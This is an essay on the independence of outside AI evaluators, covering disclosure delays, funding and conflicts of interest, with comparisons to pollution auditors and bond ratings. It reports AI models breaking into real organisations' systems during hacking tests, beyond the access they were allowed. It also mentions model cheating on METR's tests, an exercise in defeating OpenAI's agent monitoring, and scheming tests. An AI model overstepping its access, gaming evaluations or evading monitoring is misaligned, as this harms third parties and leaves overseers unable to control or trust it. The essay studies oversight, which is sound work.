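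The operator had tightened its rules earlier that April, after Meta promoted Llama 4 with the score of an experimental version that differed from the one people could download. Singh and colleagues also complained in their paper that large companies' models appeared more often in comparisons, and the operator responded that it would change how it selected models. But it rejected their proposal to publish the scores of private versions, arguing that this made no sense for models the public couldn't try.

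That objection is weaker for safety tests. Hardly anyone may care that an abandoned chatbot scored poorly, but the public might want to know if an unreleased model helped a tester plan a biological attack. The developer's staff may still be using the model internally, and the next version may have the same weakness.

A developer could exploit outside safety evaluations in a similar way. It might hire five evaluators, let each write an honest report, and permit publication of only the most favourable. The public would see one reassuring report and not know about the other four.

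## When is a quiet period justified?

A developer that blocks an unfavourable report may mean to hide it for good. In a quiet period, a body that holds findings agrees or chooses to say nothing publicly for a limited time. Evaluators and developers may encounter four kinds:

| Quiet period | Who imposes it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo until a model's release | The developer, usually by contract | The launch, on a date the developer chooses |
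| Unfinished investigation | Whoever is investigating | The investigator's decision that the facts are clear enough |
| Pre-election period | The government, on its own staff | Polling day |
| Share offering | Securities law, on the company and its banks | A set time after the sale |

A developer can prolong a quiet period by postponing a launch, and an investigator can prolong one by looking for more facts. The silent party has much less control over when a quiet period ends if it is tied to an election or a share offering.

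Delaying publication can be useful. If an evaluator finds a prompt that makes a model explain how to sabotage a water plant, publishing the prompt before the developer has blocked it would help attackers. Early findings can also be incomplete. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, discovered the falsified transcripts only on their third visit. Letting the developer reply first is also fair, since the developer may be able to show that the evaluator tested a faulty copy of the model.

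However, a warning published after launch can't affect the decision to launch. The developer can advertise the model during the quiet period, so the public hears only one side. The end date may also move, and people who don't know about the quiet period can't ask when it will end.

Evaluators sometimes hide a quiet period. METR warns its staff that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information by exclusion, and it trains new employees with mock questioning. This makes sense, because otherwise a refusal to answer would reveal that they have access. But it also keeps outsiders from knowing when an embargo has begun.

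### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, created FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing models. OpenAI paid for it, but Epoch needed the company's permission to say so. The facts came out in stages:

- November 2024: Epoch announced the benchmark without naming OpenAI. It had asked for permission to do so before the announcement, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.
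- 20 December 2024: OpenAI unveiled its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, while earlier models had managed less than 2%, as Fortune (2025) reported. Epoch now had permission and thanked OpenAI in a new version of its paper, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.
- By 19 January 2025: A forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that contractors had been kept in the dark. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in a reply. He said there was a separate set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen, but bruce, a forum user who kept dated notes, recorded the project lead's correction that this set did not yet exist.
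- By 24 January 2025: Epoch had published its clarification. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and would have the solutions to all but 50.

OpenAI and Epoch's leaders knew about the funding throughout. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew that an AI company was paying, but not which one. More than 60 of the mathematicians reportedly did not know that OpenAI was involved.

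OpenAI could have disclosed its funding and its access to the data at any time. Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch from doing so, but Epoch later acknowledged that it could have told every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor. It could also have postponed its announcement until it had permission to name OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the contributors' confidentiality agreements covered only the problems, so those who learned about the funding were free to complain.

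None of the usual defences justifies this delay. There was no flaw to fix, and Epoch already knew who was paying it. Meanwhile, OpenAI could present o3's score to people who did not know that the company had the answers.

This doesn't mean OpenAI cheated. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. Commenters pointed out that a company could benefit from the problems without training on them, for instance by testing many experimental models on them and keeping the design that did best.

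Besiroglu wrote that Epoch "should have negotiated harder" for the right to tell contributors. Epoch promised to tell future contributors and the public from the start about sponsors and their data access. In the same forum discussion, however, an Epoch employee said that the organisation's next benchmark hadn't yet reached a stage that required major public disclosures, and would not publicly commit to keeping it private.

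### The Irregular cases

Irregular, the security company that assessed GPT-5, tests models' hacking skills in simulated computer networks. In spring 2026, some of its simulations had unintended internet access. Models from four developers broke into real organisations' systems, in most cases after misidentifying them as part of the exercise.

| Developer | When it happened | When the developer learned | When the public learned | Delay after the developer learned |
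|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 6 days |
| OpenAI | Probably May | 29 July | 4 August | 6 days |
| Meta | Probably May | Late July | 5 August | About a week |
| Google | May | End of July | 18 September | About 7 weeks |

The dates for Anthropic come from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said when Irregular had notified it, but not when the tests took place. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) put all the incidents in May, which can't be quite right because Anthropic's began in April.

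For most of the delay before late July, nobody seems to have known about the incidents, so that time was not a quiet period. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. Better monitoring, rather than a disclosure rule, would have shortened this part of the delay.

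Meta and Google confirmed their incidents only after journalists had reported them. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) credits the news site The Information with the Meta story. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) dates Meta's confirmation to 5 August. Google confirmed its incidents after a *Wall Street Journal* report, according to *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* (The Business Times). Google said that the three affected entities knew and that it had notified the authorities.

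Google had thought the hacks did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It may therefore never have planned to disclose them.

Irregular said in September that it had informed all four developers in late July, so it knew about them when a reporter asked on 7 August whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the company could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

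A week later, on 14 August according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not yet commented, so a reader would naturally have concluded that only three developers were involved. Further down, Irregular wrote more cautiously that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures.

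Irregular's contracts may have forbidden it to name Google, but it could still have avoided the word "all" or asked Google for permission to say that a fourth customer was affected. OpenAI wrote on 4 August that Irregular had told it about related incidents at other labs, though it did not say which.

Irregular had some reason to wait, because its audit was unfinished and publicity could have exposed the victims to further attacks. But Anthropic published within six days of finding its incidents, before it had managed to reach the third organisation. Anthropic left out the victims' names and said it would update its account if details changed. Irregular also had a reason to prefer a long investigation, because it was examining its own mistake.

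The separate announcements made the events harder to understand. Constantin argued that they made one supplier's faulty test environment look like a series of separate breakouts at different companies. But Irregular may have oversimplified in the other direction by tracing the issue to a single test scenario, since Anthropic reported three incidents in three different scenarios.

It is still unclear how many real systems the models entered in total. Irregular said incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but didn't say how many simulations it had run. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

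Several of the promised investigations had no public end date. Meta said it would publish a full retrospective "once we have all the facts". On 7 August, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta to reply by 7 September with a timeline of when it had detected the incident and told those affected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, said that its in-depth analysis was still under way and that an independent review by METR was still being planned.

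UK AISI handled a similar incident faster. On 28 July it noticed that models in one of its hacking tests had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. It told OpenAI on 3 August, and both published accounts the next day. UK AISI was also examining a test it had designed, with internet access deliberately switched on, but it published its account within a week.

### Elections and share offerings

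UK AISI's speed could be harder to repeat during an election campaign. The institute is part of a government department, and the Cabinet Office restricts what civil servants can announce before a general election. In 2024 the restrictions lasted from 25 May to 4 July. They exist to stop the government from using public money and official announcements to help the party in power. A report that a leading model was dangerous could easily become a campaign issue, particularly if the parties disagreed about regulating AI.

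Scientists have complained about these restrictions for years. Fiona Fox, who runs the Science Media Centre, a press office that connects British journalists with researchers, has argued that the restrictions keep publicly funded experts out of the news when voters need them. Nervous press officers also apply the restrictions to researchers the guidance was never meant to cover. UK AISI could reduce this problem by announcing publication dates well in advance. Government statisticians do this, and their regular releases continue during campaigns.

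The restrictions also allow exceptions when the public is at risk. In April 2017 the British government asked the High Court to let it delay a draft plan on air pollution until after the June election. The judge refused. He held that the pre-election convention did not override the government's legal duties, and pointed to an exception for protecting public health. UK AISI could make a similar argument about a dangerous model, but no court-ordered deadline would force it to publish, so ministers or senior officials might make the final decision.

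When a developer plans to sell shares to the public in the United States, securities law restricts what it can say to investors outside the official prospectus, so that it can't talk up the price. The restrictions apply only to the company and those acting for it, so an independent evaluator is normally free to speak. The company can also keep releasing the kind of factual information it regularly gives customers. It could probably still publish a system card, though cautious lawyers might cut it. The law is therefore a weak reason to hide a danger, especially since a prospectus must disclose the important risks.

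Regulators may treat an outsider's statement as the company's own if the company helped prepare it or endorsed it. A developer that edits evaluators' reports therefore has more reason to want them delayed during a share sale than one that doesn't.

American rules also used to stop analysts at the banks managing a share sale from publishing opinions on the company for 25 days afterwards. Bradley, Jordan and Ritter (2003), in *The Quiet Period Goes Out with a Bang*, studied the end of this period for companies that listed between 1996 and 2000. Analysts immediately began covering 76% of the companies, almost always with a favourable rating. Over the five days around the end of the period, those companies' shares rose about 4.1% more than would normally be expected, compared with 0.1% for companies that received no coverage.

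Most of the gain came just before the analysts were allowed to publish. Investors knew the date and apparently guessed what the analysts would say. A fixed, public end date therefore lets people prepare for the news. But waiting 25 days did not make analysts noticeably more critical of their banks' clients. If an evaluator wants to please a developer, a quiet period will only postpone the flattering report. The study measured share prices during a boom, though, and provides little evidence about whether the ratings were accurate.

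### Deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers have a way to give companies time to fix flaws without letting them decide when that time ends. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker fixes it in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days. By early 2020 the team reported that makers were fixing about 98% of flaws within the deadline.

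In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial to make the start of the period public as well. About a week after reporting a flaw, it names the maker and the product and says when the 90 days will end. It keeps the technical details private, so attackers learn little they could use.

A 90-day deadline is meant to allow time for a fix, and Irregular said it had resolved the issue before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. All four developers in the Irregular cases would have met such a deadline if it had begun in late July. If the rule had required disclosure within 30 days of the fix, the public would have learned about Google by 29 August, almost three weeks earlier than it did. If Irregular had named affected customers within a week of telling them, Google's name would have been public by about 7 August, the day the press reported Irregular's refusal to discuss other clients.

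AI evaluators can't adopt these rules unchanged. Project Zero can often find flaws in software that anyone can obtain, so it doesn't need the maker's permission to examine the software or publish its findings. An evaluator with early access to a model usually needs permission for both. Some dangerous abilities are hard to remove in 90 days, and if anyone can download the model, the developer can't recall the copies.

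### Which features answer which criticism

A fixed end date prevents a developer or investigator from extending the silence whenever it is convenient. If an investigation is unfinished on that date, the evaluator can publish what it knows and list what it is still checking, much as Anthropic did. But a report embargoed until launch comes too late to influence the launch. The evaluator would have to publish some days earlier, or the developer would have to delay the model until the report was out.

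If the public knows when a quiet period began, it can ask for the findings when the period ends. A developer may have good reason to keep an unreleased model secret, but that reason disappears at launch. The developer could then name the outside evaluators and say when their reports are due. Epoch could have told its contributors at the start that an AI company was paying, even while it waited for permission to name OpenAI.

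Neither feature stops the developer from speaking publicly while the evaluator must stay silent. The quiet period would have to apply to both sides, so that the developer could not advertise the evaluator's involvement or results until the evaluator was free to explain them.

A quiet period needs an exception for cases where waiting could cause serious harm. In the water plant example, the evaluator might learn during an embargo that the developer plans to release the model the following week without a fix. The evaluator could then warn the public about the danger without publishing the prompt. The agreement should define in advance what counts as danger and specify who decides, because a developer about to launch a model has a strong incentive to argue that the evaluator should wait.

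## What ties evaluators to the companies they examine?

A contract that lets an evaluator publish anything at any time doesn't guarantee impartial findings, because evaluators constantly make judgement calls, such as which tests to run, when to stop looking for problems and how to describe an unclear result. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for instance, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. A researcher making these calls may unknowingly favour the developer if her employer's income, her next job or a friend's company depends on the outcome.

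### Fees, free computing and access

Fees are the most obvious tie. Suppose an evaluator's largest client is due to renew its contract soon, and the client's model does something alarming in a test. The client's engineers say the test was faulty. They may be right, but the evaluator has a reason to accept their explanation sooner than it should. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC (2026) that evaluators who depended on large developers for revenue might start "rubber-stamping" to stay in favour. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought that refusing payment was not enough if the evaluator could still lose future work over an unfavourable report.

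METR accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier models, according to its *Featured Research*. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid. But METR does use "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning model use it would otherwise have to buy. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all supplied free tokens, and OpenAI did so for the Hugging Face investigation.

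Free tokens can affect an evaluator's findings because they determine how much testing it can do. If one developer gives many tokens and another gives few, the evaluator might run a test 200 times on the first developer's model and 20 times on the second's, which would make it more likely to catch a rare failure in the first model. An evaluator may also drop a test that uses many tokens because it doesn't want to ask the developer for more.

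In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined who controlled the computing, data, money and model access behind twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government institutes. They counted a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, but free credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider could withdraw them. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control these resources were at most partly independent.

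An evaluator can ask donors to pay for its computing instead of relying on the companies it examines. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant from July 2026 for this purpose. METR could probably also afford to buy more of its own tokens, but only for models that are on sale. It needs the developer's permission to use an unreleased model, whatever its budget.

A developer that controls access can therefore influence even an evaluator that takes no money. Adan and colleagues cite the researcher Meredith Whittaker, who argues that people who depend on industry resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them. METR's admission that its relationships with companies influenced the Frontier Risk Report is consistent with this argument.

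Developers can also influence the findings by choosing the evaluators, even if no evaluator changes its opinion to please them. Suppose ten honest evaluators would put the chance of a serious accident at 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 10%, an average of 5.5%. If the developer invites the three it considers most reasonable, and these happen to have the lowest estimates, the public will see an average of 2%.

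Anthropic also decides how much each evaluator may do. It has three tiers of access, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR is in the highest tier and SecureBio in the lowest.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that financial regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or decide which of them to promote.

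### Shares, jobs, friends and beliefs

An evaluator who owns shares in a developer may lose money if a harsh report delays a launch. According to Clubic, Anthropic says its evaluators should own no part of the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In one online discussion, an Anthropic employee who owned some of the company said this didn't affect their decisions much, which may be true but is hard for anyone to check, including the employee.

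An evaluator that owns no shares in AI companies can still be influenced by the shares its donors own. METR's founder once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). METR has since tightened this rule and now refuses any donation made by an employee of a frontier AI company or at an employee's direction.

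Staff who move between evaluators and developers create another tie. A METR researcher who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason not to antagonize the company. Someone who has just left OpenAI knows where to look for problems but may trust former colleagues too readily. Banning such moves would make it harder for evaluators to hire, because few people understand these systems well. Barnes complained that the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made recruitment harder, and METR's *Careers* promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Good pay gives researchers less reason to leave for a developer, but it also makes METR more dependent on its donors.

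People in a small field are also likely to have friends, partners and former mentors at the companies they examine. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a lot of AI safety work, asks staff who investigate grants to disclose such relationships if they might overlap with their work, and to update the list every year. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose any that remain in the relevant report. Disclosure is useful if it is specific, because readers can make some allowance for a reviewer whose partner helped train the model but can do little with a statement that a conflict exists.

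METR also keeps its team inside Anthropic separate from the rest of its staff. Clubic reported that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets and may shield the team from colleagues who want to stay on good terms with the company. But fewer people at METR can then notice if the team becomes too trusting.

Shared beliefs are the hardest tie to disclose, because people who hold them tend to regard them as facts. In its criticism of tests for scheming, UK AISI compared them with ape research in the 1970s, according to Transformer. Researchers then were excited by the idea of communicating with apes and misinterpreted anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language. Similarly, researchers who expect AI systems to scheme may read too much into a strange answer.

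Beliefs about AI risk can make evaluators' reports too alarming, but they can also make evaluators lenient. Suppose a researcher thinks somebody will soon build extremely powerful AI and Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. She may hesitate to publish a finding that would mainly help those rivals. She isn't protecting her income or a friend, and no rule about donations would affect her. An evaluator can reduce the problem by deciding in advance how it will interpret its results and by asking people who disagree about AI to review its drafts.

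### METR's money and its critics

METR's income has grown quickly. An early grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative that raised about $38 million for a joint programme by METR and the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC. Commitments may cover several years, so METR's annual budget has not necessarily grown fivefold, but METR should be much better able to survive the loss of any one supporter.

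METR's listed supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. UK AISI has also given it money, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. These ties are to governments rather than developers, but METR would still have a conflict of interest if, for example, it investigated the hacking test in which UK AISI let models take unauthorised actions on the internet.

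In one forum discussion, some critics denied that METR is independent of Anthropic. They pointed to about $1.5 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, which METR was then part of. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. One participant concluded that METR was not independent but knew of no better candidate.

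Much of that link has weakened. METR has left the centre, and its current list of supporters doesn't name Open Philanthropy, although the list ends with "many others". Karnofsky, who was open about the conflict of interest, has left the foundation. He and his wife now both work at Anthropic, and neither works for METR.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and others have complained about METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That answers only part of the complaint, because investors also benefit when a developer does well. METR still credits recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its website. The fund has distributed money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's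 first large funding round in 2021.

This doesn't mean that Tallinn has tried to influence METR. He has also warned for years about the dangers of AI, so he may want harsh evaluations more than a higher share price. But outsiders could judge such links more easily if they knew how much each donor gave. METR names its supporters on its website but doesn't list their contributions, while Epoch AI publishes the amount of every donation of $70,000 or more. METR's internal confidentiality policy covers information about funding and relationships with AI companies, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

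METR's published criticism is some evidence that these ties haven't compromised its independence. An evaluator that had lost its independence would be unlikely to report, as METR did in November, that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was accelerating. But METR might have been even harsher without these ties, and there is no way to check.

### Accenture's two roles

In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. The arrangement involves both payment and other business. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

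Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help companies adopt Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. The evaluator METR, by comparison, has fewer than 50 full-time employees.

Suppose Faculty finds that Claude sometimes deceives the people who use it. Accenture's consultants may have spent the previous year persuading banks and insurers to rely on Claude. A frank report would alarm those customers and could hurt Accenture's sales. Even if nobody at Accenture asks Faculty to tone it down, Faculty's managers may ask for another round of checks that they wouldn't have required for a reassuring result.

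More than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the day Anthropic announced the arrangement. They argued that developers should not own or govern their embedded evaluators, have "other significant commercial business" with them, or pay them in a way that depends on what they find. Accenture seems to break the rule on other business. A fixed fee wouldn't break the rule on payment, but pay can still depend on the findings in practice if the developer renews contracts only with evaluators it likes.

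Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. It said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out this contradiction in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Paying directly for now isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a pooled fund would take time to set up, but Anthropic set no deadline for ending the payments.

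Anthropic also presented Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage, since the firm knows how businesses use AI. A tester who has watched an insurer process claims with Claude may well spot dangers that a laboratory researcher would miss. Anthropic added that Accenture would also evaluate other developers and that Anthropic would use other evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

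If Accenture had several clients, it would depend less on Anthropic, but it would still depend on companies continuing to buy AI. It announced a similar business partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). A damaging report on either developer could make customers more nervous about both. Accenture has promised to put $1 billion of its own money into evaluation, but it will presumably want to earn that back, and the developers are the most likely customers.

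Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, while METR might find it harder to survive if several developers withdrew access at once. Faculty may depend more on the contract than its parent company, Accenture, does. Accenture could reduce the conflict by keeping Faculty's evaluators separate from the consultants who sell Claude, and by not tying the evaluators' bonuses to those sales.

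### Governments and their own industries

Government institutes don't need fees from developers, but politicians may want domestic companies to succeed. CAISI, for example, is part of the US Commerce Department, which promotes American business. CAISI also needs developers' consent to test unreleased models, so it has the same reason as a nonprofit to avoid upsetting them.

CAISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test Chinese models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models performed worse and were less secure than American ones. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for evaluations of Chinese models two months earlier. The commerce secretary presented CAISI's results as proof of American dominance.

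The findings may still be correct. CAISI ran American models through the same tests, which is the right way to support such a claim. The American and British institutes have also published unflattering results about an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But using the same tests doesn't ensure equal treatment if officials choose which weaknesses to test for and which results to publicise. If CAISI published equally prominent reports on American models that did badly, people would have more reason to trust its reports on Chinese ones.

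METR treats Chinese developers differently too, though for practical reasons. It tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without the developers' involvement, whereas American companies have usually supplied extra information and had a chance to comment on a draft. The American companies can therefore correct mistakes that might make their models look worse, and argue for milder wording. An evaluator could make the process fairer by giving every developer the same few days to comment and publishing the changes each one requested.

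Smaller countries depend on other governments as well as on developers. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each of the three international joint tests also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents led by Singapore and Britain, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running any models. If Kenya had doubted the results, it might not have been able to repeat the test.

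### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator working inside a developer relies on the developer's employees to explain the records and point out what is missing. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

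Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He suspected the real reason was his repeated warning that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

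OpenAI said that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

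The public statements don't settle who is right. OpenAI may have had good evidence that it couldn't publish without revealing more secrets or exposing itself to a lawsuit. Or it may have used a vague rule to remove people who had become inconvenient. thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. That record is a reason to suspect OpenAI, but it isn't evidence about what these three people did.

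In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI not to use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon its promise of embedded evaluators. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Balesni and Korbak had feared that it would pull back from METR in particular, but it did not. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. In November OpenAI named METR among its first embedded evaluators.

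The dismissals could still affect what those evaluators find. Balesni described former colleagues who were afraid to speak and worried that somebody would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Suppose an evaluator asks an employee for the records of one incident. A relaxed employee might mention a similar incident from the month before, while a frightened one might hand over only the requested files. The evaluator would then report honestly on one incident without knowing about the other.

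The researchers also asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help staff avoid another breach if OpenAI was right about the first, and would make it harder to dismiss people on a pretext if it was wrong. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private. These interviews would help only if employees knew what they were allowed to say and trusted the company not to punish them for saying it.

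## Do auditors report differently when the audited party pays?

Outsiders can list an evaluator's ties to a developer, but they can seldom tell whether those ties changed a report, because nobody sees what the same evaluator would have written without them. Researchers studying other industries have come closer to an answer by comparing auditors paid under different arrangements and, in one case, by having someone repeat the auditors' measurements.

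### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there that could cause serious pollution had needed to submit a yearly environmental audit. A factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, sampled waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

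Factories, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, even though an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. So many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

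Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible factories in two regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
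- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made unannounced checks at some factories under the old system. The auditors there had reported only 7% of factories above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings put 59% above it. The auditors had also reported a suspicious number of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, which would let a factory pass without looking too clean:

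| System | Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | Repeat readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit.

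Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (15 of the 34 firms in the second year). These firms were also less likely to report that a factory was within the limits when working under the new system, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Factories also responded to the new system by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary) lower than at factories under the old system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

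The dirtiest factories stood to lose the most from an honest report. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The researchers can't tell how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced them together and had too few factories to test them separately. Some would probably have done little alone. With only a central fund, a factory could still pick a lenient auditor, and random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the bonuses began, which is some evidence that they mattered. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at once, so the jump could have come from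 something else that changed at the same time.

An AI evaluator that takes no fee, such as METR, is like a Gujarat auditor who receives fixed pay but whom the factory can still choose. Some proposals would therefore have a central body assign AI evaluators.

The comparison is unfair to AI evaluators in other ways. The Gujarat auditors apparently invented numbers for reports that the regulator barely read, and there is no sign that METR or Apollo has done anything similar. METR's and Apollo's reports attract close public attention, so both have a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues thought reputation might do more to keep auditors honest in markets with only a few firms, but doubted it was enough by itself.

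Repeat checks could also catch less in AI evaluation than in Gujarat. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same model to check whether the evaluator had skipped any or made mistakes. But the Gujarat engineers had a legal limit for each pollutant and an agreed way to measure it, while rerunning METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't have settled whether to count the model's cheating as success. Factories also cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, whereas an AI developer can often ignore an honest report without penalty.

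### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The main American rating agencies used to charge investors for ratings, but later began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974, so for about four years the same bond could have a Moody's rating that its issuer had paid for and an S&P rating that investors had paid for.

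In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. Once S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bond market can't easily explain this, since it should have raised Moody's ratings as well. S&P became more generous only with bonds that probably brought in higher fees or came from weaker borrowers.

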